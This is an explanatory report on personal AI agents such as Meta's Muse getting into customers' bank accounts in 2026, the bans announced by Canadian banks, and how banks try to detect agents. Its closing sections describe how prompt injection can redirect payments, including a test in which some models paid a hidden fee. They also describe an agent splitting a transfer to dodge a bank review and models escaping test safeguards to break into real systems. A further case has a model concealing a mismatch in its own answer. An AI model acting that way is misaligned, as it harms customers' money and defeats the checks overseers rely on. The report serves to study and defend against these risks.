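PYMNTS's surveys show some of the same reluctance. Only 35% of consumers would let an agent reach their saved payment credentials, and people want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase. Among the heaviest users of AI, 37% already treat it as their main tool for managing their finances and banking, but that figure may include people who only ask it questions about a budget and never let it into an account. For them, the October restrictions changed very little, and a read-only connector would probably give them most of what they want.

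Some investment firms did let outside agents act for customers. Cohen reports that Robinhood, a brokerage popular with small investors, announced in May that customers could connect outside agents to trade shares and make credit card purchases without the customer approving each transaction. In August the German firm Scalable Capital gave outside agents more limited access. Hong reports that it let ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok analyze customers' portfolios, set up savings plans and place trades, but customers had to approve the trades, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

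Some smaller US banks were giving agents access to accounts while JPMorgan and others restricted it, as Yang describes in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*. A small bank has fewer customers to lose to an agent's mistakes and more to gain from attracting new ones, which may explain why these banks were more willing to experiment. For a customer who wanted Muse to pay the bills, the choice of bank now mattered more than it had a few months before.

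## What did the Canadian banks do?

On October 27, 2026, Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), the country's largest bank, told its staff in a memo that it would block outside AI agents, including Muse. Naim Kazmi, who runs technology and operations, and Erica Nielsen, who runs personal banking, signed the memo. They wrote that the decision followed a full security review of the technology and its capabilities, according to 凤凰网's *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

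The ban applies to third-party personal agents that try to directly access "authenticated RBC digital properties", meaning the services behind RBC's login page, such as online banking. An agent can still read the mortgage rates on RBC's public website. As worded, the ban also doesn't cover an agent that pays a shop with an RBC credit card, since it doesn't log in to RBC.

Kazmi and Nielsen named two risks. One was that agents might do things that customers did not expect. Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a $140 electricity bill, the checking account is $100 short, and the agent moves $100 out of savings to cover it. The customer may have wanted the savings left alone. This is not fraud, and better protection against hackers would not prevent it, because the agent misjudged what the customer wanted.

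The other risk in the memo was legal liability, though it is less clear whose. 凤凰网's Chinese wording seems to list liability among the risks to clients, so Kazmi and Nielsen may have meant the customer's liability, the bank's, or both. Canada's rules on fraud losses would help determine whether the customer or the bank had to pay.

RBC gave customers a slightly different explanation. In an article on its website the same day, it cited fraud and consumer harm, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) reports that a spokesperson, Jeff Lanthier, then confirmed the ban in a statement about safety and security. Liability is prominent only in the staff memo. Its prominence there suggests that it influenced RBC's decision, as it did at Bank of America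 and Schwab, whose chief executives discussed it openly. The difference between the memo and the public statements isn't evidence of a hidden motive, since a bank has little reason to tell customers that it worries about legal claims.

Neither the memo, as 凤凰网 describes it, nor Lanthier's statement gives the findings of the security review, so outsiders can't tell whether RBC saw an agent make a mistaken transfer in a test or banned agents because of what they might do.

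### Why RBC acted when it did

RBC's chief executive, Dave McKay, had hinted at the decision a week earlier, when he told Bloomberg Television that the bank was considering blocking Muse from customer information. RBC had still not made a final decision on October 22. That day, *RBC’s AI chief sounds the alarm over AI agents* (Chouiekh, 2026) reported that Bruce Ross, who leads the bank's work on AI, was worried about agents getting into customer accounts and moving money without the right safeguards.

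On the evening of the memo, McKay wrote on LinkedIn that he appreciated the time AI could save, but that "nothing is more important than the security of client information". He added that if AI was to spread through the broader economy, "trust will matter as much as capability". 凤凰网's conclusion that RBC had left no room for negotiation seems too strong, because Ross objected to access without safeguards and McKay wrote about trust that AI companies could still earn. But neither of them said publicly what an agent would have to do to be allowed access.

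MobileSyrup's *Canadian banks blocking AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) links the Canadian bans to reports of unauthorized activity at US banks. This can explain only part of RBC's decision, because McKay had said RBC was considering a block earlier in the week, before Mills's report about agents inside US accounts appeared on October 22. By then, JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi and Schwab had announced restrictions, so RBC had several American examples to follow.

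It is unclear whether Canadian banks had found agents in their own customers' accounts. CBC, the public broadcaster, asked the major banks whether they had seen similar activity, and none answered that question, according to TVB USA's *加拿大多間銀行禁止 AI 代理存取客戶帳戶 提醒切勿向 AI 透露密碼* (2026). Morgan Stanley, by comparison, had said it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms.

Muse had reached Canada before RBC acted, although Meta launched it only in the United States in September. Zuckerberg's count of Muse users on October 21 already included Canadians. RBC's ban also covers every outside personal agent, so it would have affected customers who used ChatGPT as a personal agent even if Muse had never reached Canada.

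Lanthier acknowledged that the ban might disappoint the "small portion of clients" who use these tools. This suggests that some RBC customers already had agents, but it isn't evidence that many used them for banking. It's easier for a bank to refuse a product before customers depend on it, as US banks had learned from budgeting apps.

### What the other banks said

Bank of Montreal (BMO) confirmed its own ban the day after RBC's memo. By October 29, TD and Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce (CIBC) had told CBC that they would do the same, while Scotiabank was more tentative. The table shows the positions of the six largest banks.

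| Bank | Position on outside agents | When it became public | Kind of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBC | Blocks direct access to services behind the login | October 27 | Ban |
| BMO | Does not permit AI agents to access its digital services or carry out transactions | October 28 | Ban |
| TD | Will block direct access to customer accounts | By October 29 | Ban, plus advice never to give a password to an agent or another person |
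| CIBC | Will block direct access to customer accounts | By October 29 | Ban |
| Scotiabank | Limits agents' access to its platforms while it monitors concerns | By October 29 | First step |
| National Bank | No known public position | None | Unclear |

The four banks' bans may not all have been in force by the end of October. The headline *BMO, CIBC, RBC, TD Bank block personal AI agents* (Lagerquist, 2026) is in the present tense, but the article's first sentence reports that the banks "say they will block" agents. Two weeks later, *Canada’s Big Banks to Block AI from Accessing Personal Bank Accounts* (Strickland, 2026) still described the bans in the future tense. BMO described its ban as already applying, but the Canadian banks' statements were less specific about enforcement than Schwab's.

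TD had told CBC about its ban by October 29. *The promise and perils of using AI agents for banking* (Forster, 2026) dates TD's announcement to November 4 and describes it as following RBC's. In that announcement, TD was probably telling customers about a decision it had already made.

Scotiabank's position is the least clear of the five banks that stated one. "Limits" could mean that it blocks some agents and admits others, or that it admits them but stops them from making payments. Global News' *AI agents banned by several of Canada’s biggest banks as fears grow* similarly distinguishes banks that were banning agents from banks that were taking "initial steps to limit them". A Scotiabank customer could not have told from this whether Muse would be allowed to check a balance.

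On October 28, The Canadian Press, which wrote the article BNN Bloomberg published, was still waiting for National Bank to comment, and no later statement from the bank is known. No Canadian credit union or online bank is known to have taken a position either. US customers whose bank refused agents could turn to Robinhood or one of the smaller banks that gave agents access, but no Canadian institution seems to have publicly offered similar access.

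### Did the Canadian bans leave read-only access open?

JPMorgan and Citi refused to let agents log in with passwords but said customers could still share data through approved providers. The Canadian banks' reported statements include no such exception. A Canadian customer who wanted an agent only to read a balance would therefore have found less guidance than a Chase customer.

RBC, TD and CIBC ruled out "direct" access by agents. Access through an authorized connector would normally count as indirect, so RBC could allow a read-only connector without changing its policy. BMO's policy is stricter because it does not permit agents to access its digital services at all, and a data link might count as one of those services. Neither RBC nor BMO is known to have publicly clarified whether its policy allows such connectors.

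TVB USA mentions the account-reading features of Muse and ChatGPT only in general terms, so a customer of a particular Canadian bank can't assume the connection will work there. Canada was still preparing its open-banking system, so its banks could not yet offer customers a national alternative to password logins.

The Canadian banks also differed from the American ones in what they told customers about losses. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reported that by November 20, major US banks were telling customers they were "on their own" if an agent was hacked or made a mistake. RBC cited liability as a reason to keep agents out, but there is no comparable report of a large Canadian bank rewriting its terms to make customers pay for an agent's mistakes. Canadian customers weren't necessarily better protected, because their existing contracts may already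 have made them responsible for what happened after they shared a password.

### Reactions in Canada

Most of the public discussion came from the banks, but Kevin Andrews, a technology blogger in Newfoundland, told Strickland that AI could help people manage their money better. He thought open banking would let people do this without handing over a password. "You shouldn't have to choose between useful financial technology and protecting our banking information," he said. He thought services should get access only to what they need.

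Like the banks, Andrews opposed giving an agent the password, but his argument implies that a ban solves only part of the problem. If RBC stops agents from logging in with passwords and offers them no other way in, its customers are safer but lose the agents' help, even if all they want is a warning before their checking account runs low.

Strickland says Muse can withdraw money, transfer funds and pay bills. No agent can take out cash. Canadians who heard only about the transfers may not have realized that an agent that can't make transfers could still be useful.

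Forster wrote on November 21 that agents could save customers money but that both customers and banks had reason to be cautious. By early December, none of the four banks that had announced bans was known to have lifted or loosened them.

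## What were agents seen doing, and can a bank tell one from a customer?

Most of the public evidence about agents inside North American bank accounts comes from Mills's Axios report of October 22, 2026. The report's most alarming claim has the least support.

The best-supported claim is that major US banks were detecting outside agents in customer accounts. Schwab's chief executive has said on the record that agents try to log in there, which supports this claim. Mills calls the agents unauthorized, meaning that the bank had not approved them. The customer usually had approved them and supplied the password, and Mills told CBS News that many of the cases would turn out to be no more than that. She doesn't say which banks found agents in accounts, how many they found or over what period.

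She also reports that agents contacted some banks' call centers. Their users may have asked them to. Meta advertises that Muse can negotiate a lower bill, and a customer who wants a late fee refunded might well send an agent to ask. Barmann gives contacting customer service as an example of agents exceeding their authority, but Mills's wording doesn't support that, because she lists contact with call centers as an alternative to actions that appear independent of the user's instructions.

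A bank still has reason to be wary of such a call. In a survey reported in American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*, 57% of banks said they had encountered deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) several times in the past year. An employee who hears a synthetic voice reciting a customer's details can't easily tell a helpful agent from a thief using a cloned voice.

The most alarming claim is that some agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. A bank sees what an agent clicks but not what the customer told it to do, and Mills's own sources said that many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. If so, it is hard to see how those banks could know that an agent had ignored its instructions without asking the customer, and Mills doesn't say that anyone did. A customer might also disown an instruction that turned out badly.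 The claim may still be true, since Meta's employees had similar worries about Muse, but Mills's report doesn't establish it.

All the sources for these claims are anonymous. Neither of the two spokespeople Mills cites confirmed the claims. Chase's gave advice about passwords, and Morgan Stanley's said the bank hadn't seen rogue agents on its platforms. Bank employees have a legitimate reason to stay anonymous when they discuss security weaknesses. But several of the banks had announced restrictions only days earlier, and their employees may have wanted the restrictions to look necessary.

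Much of the alarm was also about the future. Executives called the situation horrifying, and one official had grave concerns about how agents might affect customers' finances. Banks were planning how to restore customers' access the day after a serious incident. This planning was sensible, but it doesn't show that an incident had happened.

Mills names no customer who lost money and gives no amount. By early December, no bank, agent maker or customer was known to have publicly reported that an outside agent had caused a loss from a US or Canadian bank account. This is some evidence that such losses were not yet common, but weaker evidence that there were none, because banks rarely publicize individual losses and may not recognize the ones agents cause. The Paypers' *Darwinium research exposes fraud blind spots as agentic commerce grows* reports that 52% of organizations in a survey could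 not explicitly track or label fraud that involved AI. An agent's mistake would be even harder to find in a bank's records, because it would look like a transfer that the customer made and later regretted.

### How often did Schwab block an agent?

Schwab is the only large firm known to have given numbers. On October 16, Wurster told Bloomberg TV that his weekly report showed the big agents being blocked "in the tens and twenties" (McKay, 2026, *After Muse Launch, U.S. Banks Are Saying Hell No to AI Agents*, Gizmodo). On October 28, he told advisers that Schwab might see a particular agent try to log in "30, 40, 50 times" in a week (Cohen).

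The higher figure may mean that attempts roughly doubled in twelve days, which is plausible for products that were gaining users quickly. But Wurster was speaking loosely both times and may have been counting different things. The later figure is for one agent, so the total for all agents could be higher. However, an agent that fails to log in may try again, so fifty blocks could involve far fewer than fifty clients.

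Even so, fifty blocks a week is a small number. About 2.5 million people used Muse every day in October, so that is one block for every 50,000 daily users, though most of them presumably have no Schwab account. One Schwab employee could have checked that many by hand, although Mills wrote that agents were getting into banking systems faster than banks could respond.

Schwab may not be typical. It is mainly a brokerage, and people are more likely to want an agent to pay a bill from a checking account than to manage their investments. JPMorgan or Bank of America could have seen many more attempts, but neither has published a count.

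### Four situations behind the word "rogue"

The word "rogue" covers four situations that have little in common except the software. An agent may do exactly what its user asked, it may misunderstand the user, an attacker may take control of it, or a criminal may run their own bot.

An agent that obeys its user is rogue only in Wurster's sense, that the bank didn't approve it. If a client gives Muse a password and asks for an account balance, and Muse reports it, the client has broken the firm's rules but nobody has lost anything.

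A customer may ask an agent for help and get something they didn't want because the agent misread the request. Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent may take an unexpected action while pursuing its assigned goal. The action may be hard to spot in real time, and the problems can compound if the agent continues. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel subscriptions they no longer use, and the agent cancels the monthly payment for their home insurance because they haven't made a claim in years. The agent reports success, and the customer may not find out until they need the insurance.

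An attacker can also hijack an agent, for example through a prompt injection. Faulkner (2026), in *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describes a hypothetical case that he considers likely. A customer authorizes an assistant to handle some financial tasks, an attacker makes it send a large transfer, and the bank approves the transfer because the login looks legitimate. Faulkner is the chief executive of Darwinium, which sells fraud detection.

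A criminal can steal or buy a customer's password and have a bot use it, without involving the customer's own agent. Banks have fought such bots for years, and AI can make them more capable. In these cases, the customer never chose to let any software into the account.

| Situation | Who supplied the login? | Does the customer want the action? | Public evidence from US and Canadian banks by early December 2026 |
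|---|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys its user | The customer | Yes | Good: Mills's sources and Schwab's counts both point to customers who invited agents in |
| The agent misreads its user | The customer | No, although it grew out of a real request | Weak: anonymous reports of actions that appeared independent |
| An attacker hijacks the agent | The customer | No | No known public case |
| A criminal runs a bot | The criminal, who stole it | No | An established kind of fraud, but with no public count of how many such bots are AI agents |

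A bank that blocks every outside agent it detects will prevent some mistakes and hijackings, but it will also turn away agents that are doing what their users want. The case for the block therefore depends on how common and how damaging the mistakes and hijackings are, and there is little public evidence on either.

Some of the alarm about "rogue" AI is unrelated to customers' agents. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that experimental OpenAI models escaped the safeguards around their tests and got into systems at several organizations, including the AI startup Hugging Face. Several banks then examined the agents they had built for their own use. According to people familiar with the changes, banks limited how long these agents could keep working, denied them access to passwords and separated them from critical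 systems.

Those incidents probably made bank executives more nervous about AI agents in general. One told Mills that it was hard to tell whether a user had authorized an agent or the agent had gone rogue and gained access to an account. But an AI model that hacks into a company's systems doesn't need a customer to share a password, so a rule against Muse wouldn't keep it out.

### How banks recognize software

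Banks look first at the visitor's device and network. A web page can read details from the visitor's browser, such as the screen size, installed fonts, time zone and some hardware details. Together these form a browser fingerprint, which the bank can compare with those of the devices the customer normally uses. The network address helps show whether the visit comes from a home connection or a data center.

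Banks can also study a visitor's behavior, such as typing and pointer movement. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared people with seven AI agents and found that the people typed more slowly and less regularly than any of the agents. People move the pointer along a continuous path to reach a button, but the agents' pointers jumped straight to the place where the agent clicked.

The pattern of the whole session is another clue. Most customers check a balance and perhaps pay someone they have paid before. A visitor who goes straight to the transfer page, adds a payee and empties the account looks suspicious even if the typing seems human. Some agents attach cryptographic signatures to their requests, which makes them easy to identify, but signing is voluntary.

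According to Faulkner, banks built their fraud controls on the assumption that a human is behind every session. Those controls worked fairly well against older bots, which behaved differently from people and didn't connect from the customer's device. A bot trying a list of stolen passwords also tends to fail many times before it succeeds.

A personal agent with a valid password causes none of those failures, because it logs in to one account and succeeds on the first try. With ChatGPT, the customer types the password and any security code, then leaves. The bank may correctly conclude that a person logged in and still be wrong about who makes a transfer two minutes later. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes a new identity problem in which the party that logs in to move money may not be the customer.

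Device and network signals remain useful because a browser in a data center looks different from the customer's laptop. But honest customers also buy new laptops, and some connect through an employer's network that runs through a data center. These signals help even less when an agent works in a browser on the customer's own computer. Wang and colleagues note that such an agent's traffic comes from a residential network, and that its browser may identify itself the same way as an ordinary one.

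### How well did detection work in tests?

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, published the most informative test. They built a website that recorded visitors' browser details and behavior, and asked each visitor to book a flight, shop online and take part in a forum. Seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Meta's Manus, each completed 1,000 trials. Fifty-six students provided 546 human sessions for comparison. The researchers trained a program on 80% of the sessions and tested whether it could identify the visitor in the other 20%.

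They scored the program with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms. The program scored 0.82 using browser details alone and 0.9994 using behavior alone. It made no mistakes when it used both.

A bank couldn't expect a result this good. When the researchers trained the program on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, the score for behavior alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser details brought it back up to between 0.93 and 0.97. But browser details were a better clue in the study than they would often be in practice, because the students used their own computers while the researchers ran the agents on a few test machines or in the makers' clouds. None of the tasks involved a bank, and the study came out in May, before Muse existed.

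The program needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance with both kinds of signals, and about three minutes with behavior alone. The agents typically finished a task within three minutes, so a bank that waited for the most reliable answer might get it after the agent had submitted a payment. The bank could still hold the payment while it decided.

The researchers also tested the agents against free bot controls from the internet company Cloudflare, which websites already use. These fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself. The other six agents finished their tasks. Large banks can afford better tools, so the result is better evidence about the average website than about JPMorgan.

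Older tools miss agents partly because they were designed to label every visitor as either a human or a bot. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such detectors and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. Three of the detectors each mistook between 30% and 39% of these sessions for human ones. The fourth flagged every session as a bot, but the researchers think this was a coincidence. When they retrained detectors with "agent" as a third label, those detectors identified every agent session correctly.

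So a bank may be able to improve its detection a good deal by retraining its existing software. But the perfect score comes from one agent in a laboratory. The people in the test were also solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, while Claude was filling in forms, reading pages and logging in. The detectors may have partly learned to distinguish those activities.

### What do banks think they can detect?

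Surveys give a gloomier picture than the laboratory tests, though they measure what people believe about their systems and not how the systems perform. The most relevant figure comes from Darwinium's survey, in which 52% of banks said they could not tell good agent traffic from bad, against an average of about 40% across industries. (The 52% of organizations that couldn't label AI-assisted fraud is a separate result from the same survey.)

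Darwinium's *Navigating Agentic Commerce* reports a survey of 500 leaders in fraud, risk and security, 70% of them in the United States and 30% in the United Kingdom. Only 40% worked in banking or financial technology, so the figure for banks is based on at most about 200 people. Darwinium dates the survey to early 2025, but it asked about security plans for 2026, so it may have been later. Either way, the survey came before Muse. Darwinium also sells a remedy for the problem it measured.

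Across all the industries in the survey, 48% of organizations allowed agents by default and monitored them afterwards, while 31% blocked any agent they hadn't approved. The others decided case by case. In October, the large US banks chose the stricter approach for password logins, which makes sense because a mistake at a bank can cost a customer their savings. Faulkner adds that 55% of respondents had seen legitimate agents take actions in customer accounts. It isn't clear how all of them knew the agents were legitimate, since so many organizations said they couldn't tell.

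BioCatch's *World banking leaders see AI agents as industry's greatest vulnerability* (2026) reports a larger survey of 1,440 people who work on fraud, money laundering, risk and compliance at banks in 25 countries. Of them, 72% expected it to be very difficult to tell legitimate AI-assisted actions from malicious ones. BioCatch also sells fraud detection, and the 72% figure reflects a prediction. Merchants seem no better off than banks. Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026) found that only 23% of them could tell AI-driven traffic from human traffic, which should be easier because it doesn't require judging intent.

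### Why a good detector can still be wrong most of the time

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if agents are rare. The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any particular bank.

Suppose a bank has one million logins, 1,000 (0.1%) by agents and 999,000 by people, and its detector catches 95% of the agent logins and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones.

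- It flags 950 agents and misses 50.
- It also flags 9,990 people.
- Of the 10,940 flags, 950 are right, which is about 9%.

If this bank refused every login its detector flagged, it would turn away more than ten customers for each agent it stopped. Asking flagged visitors for further proof of identity would annoy people less, but an agent's user could often supply it.

Catching more agents would barely help, because the detector would still wrongly flag 1% of people. Even if it caught all 1,000 agents, only about 9% of its flags would be right. Cutting the rate of wrongly flagged people to 0.1% would reduce the false alarms to 999, and about half of the flags would then be right. If agents made 5% of the logins, about 83% of even the original detector's flags would be right.

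Laboratory studies are too small to show whether a detector wrongly flags so few people. The test portion of Wang and colleagues' data would have included about 109 human sessions. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a detector that makes no mistakes in 109 sessions could still have a true error rate of nearly 3%. Confirming a rate of 0.1% would take thousands of human sessions, which banks, unlike university researchers, have enough customers to collect.

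If Schwab's detector wrongly flagged even 1% of human clients, Wurster's weekly report would probably show thousands of blocks instead of dozens. Schwab therefore seems to block only when it is fairly sure. It may look for signs that identify known products, since Wurster can give a count for a particular agent. That would avoid blocking human clients but let through more of the agents that lack those signs, so Schwab could have missed more agents than it blocked.

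### Why detection cannot show consent

Even with a perfect detector, a bank could tell only whether software or a person was operating the browser. It couldn't tell whether the customer had agreed to what the software was doing, because the customer gives that agreement elsewhere, usually in a chat with the agent.

Suppose a bank receives a request to send $900 to a new payee. An agent may be paying an apartment deposit, as its user asked. The agent may have misread an email and chosen the wrong landlord, or an attacker's message may have given it a false account number. Or a criminal's bot may be using a stolen password. In each case, the bank receives the same form with the same kind of information.

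ASIS International's *Defending Against Online Fraud in the Age of Agentic AI* reports research in which legitimate assistants and malicious agents had identical technical characteristics. That isn't true of agents in general, since Wang and colleagues could tell seven products apart. But knowing the product isn't enough to tell whether an agent is acting for the customer, because a thief can use the same product, and an attacker can hijack an agent without changing how it types or scrolls.

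This makes the false-alarm problem worse for a bank that only wants to stop thieves. Suppose criminals sent 10 of the 1,000 agents in the illustrative example and customers sent the other 990. The detector would flag nine or ten of the criminals' agents, but these would make up fewer than one in a thousand of its flags.

A customer's consent also may not cover everything an agent does. The customer may have agreed to let it log in but not move money, or may have told it months ago to "take care of the bills" without expecting a $900 bill. The bank can ask the customer to confirm the payment, but this works only if the request reaches the customer and not an agent that reads their messages.

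A bank that can't tell whether a customer or an agent made a payment can still judge the payment itself. Faulkner says the banks that dealt best with scams that trick customers into sending money had built up a broad view of each customer's behavior over time. For example, a $140 payment to the customer's usual electricity company is probably safe whoever made it, but a $900 payment to a stranger is worth checking even if the customer entered it personally.

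This approach protects money without the bank needing to know whether an agent is present, and it is probably more useful to a bank than a slightly better agent detector. But the bank learned what normal behavior looks like from years of watching people, so an agent that pays bills at three in the morning may look like a thief even when it is doing exactly what the customer asked.

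## How could an agent with account access lose a customer's money?

An agent could lose a customer's money if an attacker tricks it, if it makes a mistake, or if it overrides a limit in order to finish a task. Thieves could also steal the customer's login from the company that runs the agent.

### Hidden instructions

Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a $140 electricity bill that arrived by email. The bill is fake and contains text, invisible to the customer, saying that the utility has changed its bank account. If the agent uses the new account, it sends $140 to a thief and reports the bill as paid. This kind of prompt injection works because an AI model receives the customer's request and the email as one stream of text, and according to Check Point Research, models cannot always separate instructions from data.

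Criminals have started trying to trick agents into paying them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes a live website that posed as the documentation for a piece of programming software. Text hidden from human visitors told agents that they needed a $3 developer license. In July 2026, Zscaler's researchers built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it on this site with 26 AI models in turn. Four models paid: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

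The researchers used no real money and set no spending limit, because they wanted to see the worst that could happen. Their custom-built agent also lacked the checks that Meta and OpenAI put on their own products. The experiment shows that some models will follow instructions on a web page to pay a stranger, but it can't show how often this happens to customers. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested on the site, so Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks.

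Other security companies have found similar traps. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at Forcepoint found a complete PayPal transaction embedded in a web page, with instructions for agents that can pay. Check Point's detections of longer malicious texts, which are more typical of attacks through web pages and documents, rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. These companies sell protection against such attacks, and they counted attempts, which may all have failed.

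### How often do the attacks work?

AI companies and security firms measure this risk by attacking models themselves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model in July 2026, has some of the most detailed figures. It includes a test that the security firm Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. Participants in a competition tried to write hidden instructions that would make an agent do irreversible harm, such as making a payment its user didn't want. The organizers kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across models. The score is the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of tries.

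*FrontierBreach*, by another security firm, PromptArmor, covers newer models. The firm hid its attacks in long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy.

| Model | Gray Swan test: attacker succeeds within 15 tries | PromptArmor test: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | 38.6% (version 1.1) |
| Muse Wonder | No result | 15.2% |
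| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | No result | 7.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | No result | 2.4% |

The two columns measure different things, so a model's scores can't be compared across them. Both publishers also have an interest in the results. Anthropic's model came first in the test it reported, and PromptArmor advertises that its attacks succeed where other tests fail. Still, in both tests Muse Spark was several times easier to trick than Opus 5. Neither test seems to have covered Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta's agent used at launch. The newer Muse Wonder was tricked by about one attack in seven, but PromptArmor tested it without Sentinel, which might have stopped some of those attacks.

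Safeguards outside the model can greatly reduce how often attacks succeed. In Anthropic's test of agents that use a web browser, professional attackers had ten tries in each of 129 situations. Without safeguards, 3.7% of their attempts worked against Opus 5. Anthropic then added one filter that checks what the agent reads and another that checks what it is about to do, and no attempt worked. Against the previous model, Opus 4.8, attacks worked 31.5% of the time without the filters and 0.08% with them.

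The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls this a big deal, given OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. The result is very good, but 129 situations are too few to prove that an agent is safe. By the rule of thumb used earlier for detectors, attackers could still succeed in about 2% of such situations. The result also applies only to Anthropic's software. Mythos 5, another of the company's most powerful models, failed 29.7% of the time without the filters, so a customer can't judge how well an agent resists attacks by how clever it seems.

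More recent models still fail to resist some attacks. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that about one in 35 attacks hidden in outside material succeeded against OpenAI's model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model got worse at resisting malicious text that users paste in themselves, which could happen when a customer copies an invoice into a chat and asks the agent to pay it.

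Less is known about Muse. In June, VentureBeat found that Meta had published no safety report of this kind for its closed models, and no figure for Muse with Sentinel running has become public since.

Even a low failure rate can matter when millions of people use the same product. Suppose one in 1,000 of Muse's 2.5 million daily users, or 2,500 people, came across a malicious page each day. (The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, since nobody has published a real one.) If 0.2% of the attacks worked, which is Opus 5's rate for a single try in the Gray Swan test, attackers would hijack five agents a day. At Muse Wonder's rate in the PromptArmor test, they would hijack 380. Most real attacks are probably cruder than the ones in these tests, and a hijacked agent doesn't always lose money. But attackers can use the same malicious page against many agents at no extra cost.

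### Ordinary mistakes

An agent can also make the wrong payment without anyone attacking it. If a customer asks it to send $900 to Alex, meaning the landlord, the agent might pick a cousin named Alex from the list of payees. It might also pay last year's electricity bill instead of the current one.

There seems to be no published figure for how often personal agents make such mistakes with real payments. The Opus 5 system card has some indirect evidence. Anthropic reviewed more than a million records of the model's training and found a "surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, or one that differed from its own reasoning. In a separate case, the model calculated $3,300 for a multiple-choice accounting question, but that was not among the options. It guessed that the expected answer was $3,600 and left out the figures that would have exposed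 the mismatch.

Anthropic saw misleading answers this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and paying a bill differs from answering a multiple-choice question. But the accounting case matters for banking because a customer who read only the final answer would have seen nothing wrong. An agent's report that it paid the right amount is weak evidence that it did, so the customer has to check the bank's record.

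A reliable reference seems to help agents choose correctly. In a second experiment, Zscaler's researchers showed the same number of models a fake copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and asked which web addresses they could trust. No model accepted the fake when it could also see the official site. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one version of the test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. The fake site contained hidden instructions, so the experiment didn't test judgment alone. The results still suggest that an agent is less likely to make a mistake when it pays someone already on the customer's payee list than when it has to find the account details on the web.

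### Going beyond the instructions

Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay an $1,800 rental deposit today, and the bank holds any transfer above $1,000 for review. The agent sends two transfers of $900. The customer gets what they asked for, but the agent has evaded a check meant to protect them. If the rental listing was a scam, the review might have saved the customer's money.

By October, bank executives had heard about much more dramatic cases. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards for the test (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share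 AI models and datasets. The software developer Simon Willison explains on his blog that the models were trying to get the answers to the test, and he calls the break-in accidental on OpenAI's part (Willison, 2026).

Dubach (2026), who reconstructed the case from the companies' reports, writes that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. The agents reached five customer datasets, a database and some internal credentials. Hugging Face found no unauthorized change in the software it released.

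The agents also broke into a Modal Labs customer's systems and a user's account on another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The second break-in most resembles what banks fear, although nobody has named the service.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. This happened in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the models were supposed to attack a practice target, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test connected to the internet.

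The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that the target was real. CyberScoop reports that Opus 4.7 recognized this and kept attacking, while Mythos 5 convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The newest model, which Anthropic had not released, stopped. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic found that two newer models took harmful actions much less often, but still at "concerning rates". They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would have done in a real one.

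None of these incidents is known to have involved a bank account or stolen money. In all of them, people had told the models to attack something, whereas a customer might ask Muse to pay a bill. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how likely a personal agent is to empty an account. But they do show that a capable model may treat a security barrier as another problem to solve to reach its goal.

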